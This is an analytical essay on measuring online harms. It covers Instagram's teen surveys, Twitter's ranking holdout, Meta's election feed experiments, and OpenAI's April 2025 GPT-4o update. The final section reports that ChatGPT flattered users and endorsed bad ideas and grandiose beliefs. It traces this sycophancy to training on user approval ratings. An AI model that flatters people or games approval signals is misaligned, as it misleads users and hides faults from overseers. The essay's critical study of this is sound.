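Béjar testified that, as of September 2023, neither he nor the teenagers he knew could find a way for a minor to flag an Instagram conversation as an unwanted sexual advance. A count of such flags would have been zero. He adds that the available categories often make people misdescribe what happened to them, which also makes the counts for other problems less accurate.

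Facebook had learned years earlier how much the design of a complaint form matters. In focus groups and interviews that a Yale team ran for the company, teenagers associated the word "report" with authority and getting into trouble. They preferred "This post is a problem". Béjar testified that 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed an early version of the company's questions about bullying, and that 82% completed a later version with more steps. The redesign probably does not account for the whole increase. Slides in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* describe a randomized comparison in late 2012, in which 77% completed an old form and 80% completed a new one. The larger increase may reflect several rounds of changes or a different definition of completion. In either case, an operator who changes a complaint form can no longer compare new counts with old ones.

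Respondents to the 2021 survey blocked or muted accounts more often than they took any other action, but it is hard to tell from a block alone what went wrong. Béjar points out that a teenager might block a predator or a friend who is being annoying that day, and he recommends that platforms ask for the reason.

### The figures for young teenagers

Béjar's email to Zuckerberg also said that in the past week, 21.8% of users aged 13 to 15 had been bullied, 39.4% had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, and 24.4% had received unwanted sexual advances. All three figures were too high because they were percentages of users that age who had had at least one bad experience, rather than of all users that age. Company researchers had supplied the figures, and Béjar learned only later that they hadn't been adjusted for this. He put the adjusted figures, including 13% for unwanted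 advances, in a later email to Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram.

The court exhibit allows a rough check. It shows that 54.1% of respondents aged 13 to 15 had experienced at least one of their five issues, so the share who had received unwanted advances should be about

0.244 × 0.541 ≈ 0.132

or 13%. The same conversion gives about 12% for bullying and 21% for feeling worse about oneself. These fit the results that Instagram gives separately for boys and girls of that age. Bullying had affected 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls, while 14.6% of boys and 27.4% of girls had felt worse about themselves. An average over both sexes would have hidden the fact that the two problems fall on different groups.

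More figures for this age group became public in 2026, when a court filing released parts of Mosseri's 2025 deposition. *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (Rozen, 2026) reports that 19% had seen nudity or sexual images they did not want to see, and about 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. Mosseri said that most explicit images are sent in private messages, and that many people don't want Meta to read those. A survey can cover unwanted images in private messages, where labeling a sample of content would intrude on users' privacy.

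### How far to trust the answers

In the same deposition, Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". One reason is that people often recall an event as more recent than it was, and someone who had a bad experience a month ago may want to mention it even if the question covers only the last week. The TRIPS team offered the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" so that such people could report the older experience, and the 2021 survey did the same. The questions Béjar now proposes that regulators require, such as "In the last 7 days, did you receive any unwanted sexual advances?", do not include that option. If platforms adopted them as written, the results would probably be higher than Instagram's and would not be comparable with them.

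A single question on bullying covered threats, insults, disrespect, exclusion and inappropriate contact, so the 28% who witnessed bullying may include many who saw only a rude comment. The survey also let users decide what counted as an unwanted advance, so their standards varied, but the recipient usually knows better than a moderator whether an advance was welcome.

Nonresponse is harder to assess. Only 67.5% of respondents finished the survey, and because age was the last question, the results by age exclude everyone who gave up. If the same share of young teenagers dropped out, and none of them had received an unwanted advance, the weekly rate would fall from 13% to about 9%. This calculation doesn't cover people who ignored the invitation, whose rate could be higher or lower. In 2021, Facebook published annotations to slides from another Instagram survey, warning that systematic nonresponse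 meant the results did not generalize to all Instagram users.

These errors matter much less when researchers compare the production group with the holdout. Both groups answered the same questions and presumably had similar memories and similar reasons to quit, so most of the bias should cancel out. The finding that Instagram's changes reduced exposure to disturbing images is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many people saw those images.

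Unlike a user report, a survey answer doesn't identify a particular post or message, which is the survey's most serious limitation for diagnosis. The TRIPS team hoped to link answers to specific content within two years. Without that link, Instagram could not work out what share of the content behind people's bad experiences broke its rules, which was one of the main questions in Béjar's email.

A later Instagram study began to link teenagers' survey answers to the content they saw. Reuters' *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* reports that teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw a lot of material that Meta's own advisers favored limiting. These posts may make teenagers unhappy with their bodies, or teenagers who are already unhappy may linger on such posts and so receive more of them. Instagram would need an experiment to distinguish between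 these explanations, but the comparison at least identified a type of content to test.

The survey was also slow. The researchers launched it on June 30, 2021, but did not begin the analysis until September 7, after ten weeks spent mostly on cleaning and weighting the data. They planned the next round for December 16. At the same pace, a fault that began just after the first round would not have shown up in the analysis until late February 2022, more than seven months later. TRIPS ran continuously, so it was better suited to catching sudden changes.

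### Meta's defense

Béjar said his approach met resistance from managers who had built their careers on reducing prevalence. Meta denied this in the Wall Street Journal's *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023). Its spokesman Andy Stone called it "absurd" to suggest that the company had begun perception surveys only in 2019, or that the surveys conflicted with prevalence metrics. He said Meta valued and acted on both.

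The internal documents support part of this. TRIPS existed before BEEF, and its staff encouraged product teams to use it in experiments. Prevalence is also worth measuring because moderators can apply one definition every month, the result doesn't depend on who agrees to answer, and the company can remove each violation found in the sample. But running both surveys and prevalence checks doesn't show that they had equal influence. Béjar's team had proposed formal goals for reducing bad experiences as users defined them, and according to his notes, Instagram did not adopt all of the team's recommendations on measurement, reporting and goals.

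In August 2026, Béjar testified in four US states' federal case against Meta, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*. He told the jury that the company had put profit ahead of safety, which Meta denies. In a separate case in Tennessee, a senior Meta data analyst argued that the company should not publish its user research because outsiders would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

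The 24.4% figure gives that argument some support, because people can easily quote it without knowing what it is a percentage of. But the mistake began inside the company and reached its chief executive before anyone corrected it. Outsiders can check the correction only because the survey slides became public.

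## Control groups at Twitter and Meta

Instagram's holdout group in 2021 had missed only six months of changes by a few teams. Twitter ran a simpler comparison for much longer. When it began ranking the home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. It also assigned a random share of new accounts to this group. The comparison eventually showed that ranking increased the reach of right-wing parties more than that of left-wing parties in most of the countries examined, but it couldn't show why.

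### How Twitter measured amplification

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the control group with another 4% of users who had the ranked timeline. The control group contained 11.6 million accounts, nearly 2 million of them active each day, according to The Conversation's *Twitter’s algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. The researchers examined tweets from legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020.

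They defined a party's reach as the number of users who saw at least one of its tweets that day. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second. Amplification was

a = ((R + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1) × 100%

where R is the party's reach in the ranked group and C is its reach in the control group. The 4 adjusts for the ranked group being four times as large, and the small additions prevent division by zero. If 12,000 ranked users and 1,500 control users saw a party's tweets, amplification would be about 100%, which means that ranking doubled the party's reach.

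In Canada, ranking raised the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. In the United Kingdom, the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The main right-wing party also gained significantly more than its left-wing rival in France, Japan, Spain and the United States, but the difference in Germany was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common fear that ranking favors extremes.

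When the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true, because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's reach from 100 users to 200. In the unranked timeline, no user sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 200 users. If ranking shows the first party's politicians to separate audiences, that party reaches 400 users and its amplification is 100%. If ranking shows the second party's politicians to the same 200 users, that party's amplification is zero. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to assess fairness by politician or by party before using the data to judge the ranking.

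### An effect without a cause

The ranked and unranked timelines differed in several ways. Ranking reordered tweets by how likely the user was to like, retweet or reply to them. It also added tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, such as tweets liked by someone they did follow. Any of these features could have favored the right. Huszár and colleagues suggest that differences in how parties used Twitter might also explain the result. To separate the causes, Twitter would have needed more groups, such as one with ranking but no tweets from accounts the user didn't follow.

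When Twitter published the results, it acknowledged that the study identified what was happening but not why, which it called "a significantly more difficult question". It also argued that amplification is a problem only if one side gets preferential treatment because of how the algorithm is built, rather than how people interact with it. That distinction is hard to apply, because Twitter chose which interactions the algorithm would learn from.

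The control group still received notifications, search results and suggestions of accounts to follow that algorithms had personalized. Twitter also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranked timeline changed between 2016 and 2020.

The study also shows that years can pass before anyone uses a holdout to investigate an important question. The researchers conceived the project in November 2019, more than three years after Twitter created the group, and published in October 2021. They had first planned to look at abuse, polarization and misinformation as well, but prioritized politics because better outside data were available.

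### When both groups share the same posts

Control users on Twitter saw tweets that people with ranked timelines had written or retweeted. Huszár and colleagues therefore warn that their experiment can't give an unbiased estimate of the effect of ranking. They think the true effect is probably larger than the measured one, because they expect this interference to make the groups look more alike.

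An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 20% of the posts on a network are hostile. The unranked feed is then also 20% hostile, while ranking raises the hostile share by half, to 30%. Writers then learn what the ranking rewards, as publishers did after Facebook's 2018 change, until 30% of all posts are hostile.

| | Hostile share of all posts | Ranked feed | Unranked feed | Measured gap |
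|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before writers adapt | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| After writers adapt | 30% | 45% | 30% | 15 points |

Without ranking, 20% of the posts users saw would have been hostile, so the full effect of ranking is 25 percentage points, of which the holdout detects 15. The change can't be seen in the ratio between the groups, because ranked users see 50% more hostile posts than the control group both before and after writers adapt. After writers adapt, however, ranked users see 125% more hostile posts than they would have seen without ranking.

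Interference can also make an effect look too large. Suppose a site promotes the posts of half of its 1,000 writers, and readers have time for a million views in total. The promoted writers get 1,200 views each and the others get 800, so the test shows a 50% advantage. If the site then promotes everyone, each writer gets 1,000 views and the advantage disappears.

A common remedy is to assign whole communities, such as towns or clusters of friends, to one version or the other. Most of the people who influence each other are then in the same group. But members of a community tend to resemble each other, which reduces the information in the sample by a factor of

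1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in each community and ρ is the correlation between them. With communities of 1,000 people and a correlation of just 0.01, the factor is about 11, so a million users provide as much information as about 91,000 independent ones. This method also works poorly for national politics, because a prime minister's posts reach every town.

### Clicks and stated preferences

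In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the ranked timeline than on the chronological one. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) investigated whether people also wanted to see the tweets chosen for the ranked timeline. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked questions about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it.

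Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the tweets on the chronological timeline varied. Ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their opponents. The researchers had predicted that ranking would make people happier and less angry, since platforms keep the versions of their ranking algorithms that bring users back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

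Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. A company that looked only at the overall figure would conclude that its ranking gave people what they wanted, and would miss the lower ratings for political tweets.

Ranking by what people say they want also has problems. When the researchers reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers, the result was less angry and less partisan. But most of the improvement came from removing opponents' tweets and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. This may be partly because the small pool contained few civil tweets from opponents. People may also give answers that make them look good. Still, Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts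 from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention.

More recent data from Twitter, now called X, suggest one way the gap could arise. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values in posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed correlated moderately with the users' own, at 0.30 on average. The values that ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with users' own, so on average ranking promoted values that users cared about less. In a replication, this second correlation was negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

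Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead X's algorithm to show users posts that conflict with their values. People mostly liked and reposted material that fit their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that did not. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and Facebook had similarly given comments 30 points. A user who argues with a post could therefore receive more posts to argue with. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence on people's behavior comes from only 961 actions by 149 participants, and the study did not test a feed that gave replies less weight.

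The faulty Bing test, in which worse search results raised both queries and revenue, is a more extreme case of a metric rising because the product failed. The rise in queries is easier to interpret if one splits the metric:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

Suppose people normally make 10 visits a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries. With poor results they need 2.2 queries per visit, so the total rises to 22. If they later lose patience and make only 8 visits, it falls to 17.6. The same fault therefore raises total queries by 10% in a short test and lowers them by 12% once people have had time to cut back on visits. Kohavi and colleagues recommended measuring sessions per user, which doesn't rise when people need more queries per visit.

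Time spent on a feed is also ambiguous. A longer visit can mean that someone is enjoying the feed or arguing with a stranger. Kohavi and colleagues report that some of their puzzling results took months to explain, so the results of even a clean experiment can take a long time to diagnose.

### Meta's election experiments

Meta allowed outside academics to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which some consenting users received a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23, while a comparison group kept the usual ranking. The chronological feed contained more posts from untrustworthy sources but only about half as much hateful and intolerant content, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and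 doesn’t) shape our political views*. People spent much less time on it. Even so, the researchers found no significant effect on polarization.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the control group did not see Meta's usual ranking that autumn. Meta introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, some of which reduced the visibility of unreliable news, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election.

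Random assignment could not protect the experiment from this, because Meta changed the ranking, which only one group had. The comparison is still valid for the feed Facebook ran that autumn, but it may overstate how well the usual ranking suppresses misinformation.

Guess and colleagues partly anticipated the objection, acknowledging that their results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used". Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat is not enough, because the ranking changed during the experiment.

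Without the emergency measures, the ranked feed would probably still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but how much less is uncertain. In the published results, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, so for every 100 such posts in the chronological feed, an equally long ranked feed had about 59. If the measures reduced the ranked figure by 24% for the entire experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 / 0.76), still 22% lower than in the chronological feed. The measures probably covered only part of the period, which makes the correction smaller. But a surge of election rumors could have hidden part of their effect, which would make the correction larger, and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

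The criticism is less damaging to the finding on polarization. The measures removed unreliable news from the ranked feed, which widened the difference between the groups and should have made any effect of that news easier to detect. But if the measures also reduced hostility in the ranked feed, they would have made any effect of hostility harder to detect.

The findings of this and related experiments weaken the claim that changing one person's feed for three months will change that person's politics. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) presents them as a challenge to the idea that resharing posts drives polarization. But as Milli and colleagues point out, such an experiment can't capture how ranking affects what everyone writes.

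*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a later paper from the same project, has a similar weakness. Its experiment removed posts by repeat spreaders of misinformation from some users' feeds. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, with no measurable effect on attitudes. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu notes that this experiment also ran during the emergency measures, which had already removed some of what it was meant to test. The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

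Rizoiu also warns against relying on the average. These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but about 60% of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5% of users saw from pages and groups. Removing the posts had no detectable effect on the heaviest consumers either, though the estimates for them are less precise.

### Turning ranking on is different from turning it off

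Meta's experiment turned off ranking for people who had used it for years. If ranking had already changed whom they followed or what they believed, turning it off for three months might not undo the change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning ranking on and turning it off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to keep either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

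People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and they used X more than people who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political views. Neither switch affected polarization or party identification.

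The accounts people followed may explain this. Ranking led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if the users returned to the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking than in those of people who had not. People who switched ranking off kept following the same accounts.

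This makes Meta's result much less reassuring, but it doesn't prove that ranking had changed Facebook users' politics. The people whose views changed on X had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The study also covered only one platform under one owner. Twitter's 2016 control group would have been better suited to this question, because its members had been chosen at random to stay off ranking. Twitter could have moved some of them to the ranked timeline and compared their attitudes with those of the rest.

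Another way to find a cause is to change only one kind of content in the feed. In the summer of 2024, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The difference was about as large as the ordinary change in these feelings over three years in the United States. The experiment lasted only a week, so the effect may have faded afterwards. The result may explain why replacing a whole feed can have no visible effect, since Meta's chronological feed reduced hateful content and increased untrustworthy content at the same time.

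Researchers can also run the ranking themselves, so that no company can change it unannounced during the experiment. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to one of three ranking algorithms during the 2024 election. More diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. However, 2,000 readers were still too few to change what everyone else on Bluesky wrote.

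### Effects that fade and harms that build up

Timing can mislead an operator even if nobody changes the ranking and the groups don't affect each other. People may click on a new feature because it is new, then lose interest. This novelty effect makes a two-week test overstate the feature's lasting appeal. The opposite also happens when users dislike a redesign until they learn where everything is.

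Plotting the effect by day can reveal either pattern, but it can also create a false one. If each day adds the same amount of independent data, the margin of error after one day is about 3.7 (√14) times as wide as after two weeks. A large first-day estimate will therefore often shrink towards zero by chance, which an analyst may mistake for fading novelty. Comparing people who have had the feature for a month with people who have just received it is more reliable.

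Harms that build slowly are even harder for short tests to detect. Suppose a change drives away an extra 0.1% of the original users each week. After two weeks the groups differ by 0.2 percentage points. If 10% of users would have left anyway, the earlier sample-size formula gives 360,000 users per group to detect this. After a year the difference is 5.2 points, and about 1,500 users per group are enough even if half would have left anyway. So a small holdout can find a harm that a far larger two-week test would miss, but only after the harm has affected everyone else for a year.

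*Puzzling outcomes in A/B testing* (Linden, 2012) describes how pop-up advertisements at Amazon won their A/B tests because they raised short-term revenue. The ads stayed on the site for months, until staff could show that they made customers less happy and reduced long-term revenue. The first test had measured revenue correctly, but the company stopped measuring too soon to see the long-term loss.

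People also carry the effects of one experiment into the next. Someone who gets bad search results for a month during a test may search less for a while afterward. An analyst who reuses the same groups for a new test could then mistake this lingering effect for an effect of the new change. Randomly reassigning users spreads the carryover evenly between the new groups, but it also ends any long-term comparison between the old ones. In 2020, Twitter could measure the long-term effect of ranking only because it had kept ranking off for the same people for four years.

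## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and encouraged bad ideas, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had first tried the update in an A/B test, and the users who received it seemed to like it. OpenAI had measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Interference between users could explain the failure at Facebook, but it can't explain this one, since one person's chatbot has little effect on another's.

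### From the first emails to the rollback

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that in March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few of his lieutenants to look into it. The senders were not complaining, so a count of complaints would have missed them, and any ratings they gave were probably favorable.

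OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the next update. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. One version, called HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said that it felt off. The team thought that it did too much to keep conversations going and that its praise was excessive, but OpenAI still released it.

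The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Complaints began at once. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and Fortune reports that the model enthusiastically encouraged them. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

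The detection delay was therefore about three days. Diagnosis was also quick. On Tuesday, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback, and a fuller account followed on Friday, May 2. Facebook's engineers had needed about five months to trace their demotion fault, but their bug was intermittent, while OpenAI had a single recent update to suspect and an older version to restore. These short delays apply only to HH, and ChatGPT had begun to flatter people before HH existed.

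### What the checks could detect

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks relevant to this update. It also tests its most advanced models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, but those tests don't cover flattery.

| Check | What OpenAI examined | What it could reveal about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Flattery, if the prompts invited it and the scoring penalized it |
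| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Dangerous advice in the situations tested, but not undue praise for a business plan |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff's own conversations with the model | A change in manner that nobody had planned to measure, but not how common it was |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Whether users objected to flattery, but not how much of it they received |

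Offline evaluations could have caught the problem, but none that OpenAI required before a launch tracked sycophancy. This was surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was working on such tests but had not finished them.

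Accounts differ on how specific the experts' warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both can be true if the team discussed the problem without formally reporting it. The difference matters because engineers can more easily choose a test for suspected flattery than for a vague unease.

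OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision. But experts' impressions also produce false alarms. Lambert (2025) notes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that new models often seem odd and that it can be very hard to say why. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 but also about 27 of the 90 good ones. If a company blocked all 35 updates that worried testers, only 8 of the blocked updates (23%) would be bad.

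Even so, a 23% chance of a bad launch justifies waiting a few days to find out more. A good A/B result would normally lower that figure, but it should barely lower it when the suspected fault is something users enjoy.

### Training on users' approval

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

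A simplified formula shows how this can happen. Let the total reward be

R = (1 − w) × P + w × U

where P is the primary reward, U is the predicted approval of users, and w is the weight on approval. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on P and 0.5 on U, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on P and 0.9 on U.

| Weight on approval (w) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
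|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The primary signal scores the frank answer higher at every value of w, but once w exceeds one-third, training favors the flattering one. The example also suggests how changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together, as OpenAI thinks happened here. If two new signals both score agreeable answers higher and each has a weight of 0.2, adding either one alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer first.

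OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and listed improvements to memory and fresher data among the other changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that staff had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time to measure each one's contribution. The system prompt may also have contributed. VentureBeat (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects".

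Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two responses and asked which they preferred. GPT-4o's training had relied on these choices before this update. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) links GPT-4o's sycophancy to a shift within OpenAI from professional evaluations towards user feedback. Schechner and colleagues report that engineers kept using the choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

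The person who rates an answer is usually the person who asked the question. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks this probably produces sycophancy. Someone who has just described their own business plan has a stake in hearing that it is good, while a stranger rating the same answer does not.

Because users' approval had become a reward signal, it was no longer an independent check on the result. Suppose flattery raises the share of rated answers that get a thumbs-up by 5 percentage points, and worse advice lowers it by 2. The A/B test then shows a 3-point rise, as it would if the advice had improved. A larger test would have measured that rise more precisely, but would not have shown whether it came from flattery or better advice. OpenAI also chose HH from several candidates partly because users preferred it, which gave flattery a further advantage.

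Later experiments confirm that bad advice can get higher ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its responses 9% higher. User ratings of Anthropic's Claude show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. This is only a correlation, and it covers only users who chose to give feedback.

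Flattery doesn't always raise ratings, though. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with versions told to be objective or sycophantic. When users pushed back on factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. In separate user studies, people found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly differently from the ordinary one. An operator who monitored satisfaction would therefore have seen a warning only about the objective version, which was the most accurate.

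### Why the A/B test and the public disagreed

In an average, mild approval from many people can outweigh strong dislike from a few. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If 1% of them couldn't stand the new personality, that was 5 million people, more than enough to fill social media with examples. In a test group of 100,000, the same 1% would be 1,000 people, and 2,000 slightly pleased users could outvote them. A thumbs-down also counts the same whether the user is irritated or appalled.

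People in the test group could not easily know that others were getting the same flattery. After the launch, everyone had the same model, and Altman had announced on X that its personality had improved, which invited people to judge it. Users could compare screenshots and recognize a pattern that each might have dismissed as one strange answer.

OpenAI's first explanation was that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is plausible, because someone may enjoy a compliment at first but stop caring after hearing many. But people in the test were more likely to return to HH daily, so the appeal lasted beyond one conversation for at least some of them. OpenAI's accounts don't include how long the test lasted or how many users were in it. If it lasted only a few days, annoyance could have built up later. If it lasted longer, many users may have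 kept enjoying the praise.

Neither explanation would have mattered much if OpenAI had measured sycophancy itself. If 10% of the old model's responses were sycophantic, the earlier sample-size formula, with an average rate of 0.125, gives the number of labels needed to detect a rise to 15%. Labelers would need to judge about 700 independent responses from each version, which is a small job for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

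The public was right about HH, but vocal users' reactions are not a reliable measure of flattery either. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested again, this time over losing the old model, Platformer reported. By early 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, according to Fortune (2026), yet some of them campaigned against its retirement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts, found that people described sycophancy as harmful, harmless and sometimes even beneficial. The April complaints were useful mainly because they included examples, such as the answer about the cereal cafe, that anyone could judge without knowing how many people were angry.

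### A baseline that moved

To undo HH, OpenAI restored GG, a version it had released in late March. But on the Sunday before the rollback, Altman had written that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version, because GG was better at math, science and coding than the version before it.

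Users had noticed too. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* connects complaints about relentless cheerfulness with the update of March 27. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* quotes an April 18 post, written a week before HH launched, that calls ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". That user may have been reacting to GG, but "suddenly" would also fit someone OpenAI had just placed in a test of HH or another candidate.

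If the fault began with GG, the detection delay was about a month, not three days. The delay may have been even longer, because GG was available for only the last five days of March and so probably can't account for all the odd emails that month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a series of updates in early 2025 that increased use of ChatGPT and made it act more like a friend.

OpenAI's A/B test could not reveal this drift, because it compared a new version with the current one. Suppose 10% of responses are sycophantic at first, each update adds 2 percentage points, and the company investigates any rise of 5 points or more over the previous version. After five updates the rate has doubled to 20%, and the company has not investigated. If it had compared each version with the original, it would have investigated at the third update, when the rate was 16%.

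A chatbot company can make that comparison more easily than a social network can. Twitter had to keep users on its old timeline for years. OpenAI can store an old model, run it on today's questions, and have judges compare its answers with the new model's blind. This controls for changes in what people ask, but it doesn't show how a person's conversations would have developed with the old model, so keeping a small group of users on that model would still be useful.

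Tracking one model family over time is less conclusive. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. The rise coincided with the release of new models, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed, or they may have come to trust AI more. Running old and new models on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

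Even an old model may be a poor standard if it was already flattering. Cheng and colleagues used people's judgments instead. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The voters can make mistakes and mostly reflect American norms, but their verdicts don't change when a company updates its model.

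### What OpenAI changed afterwards

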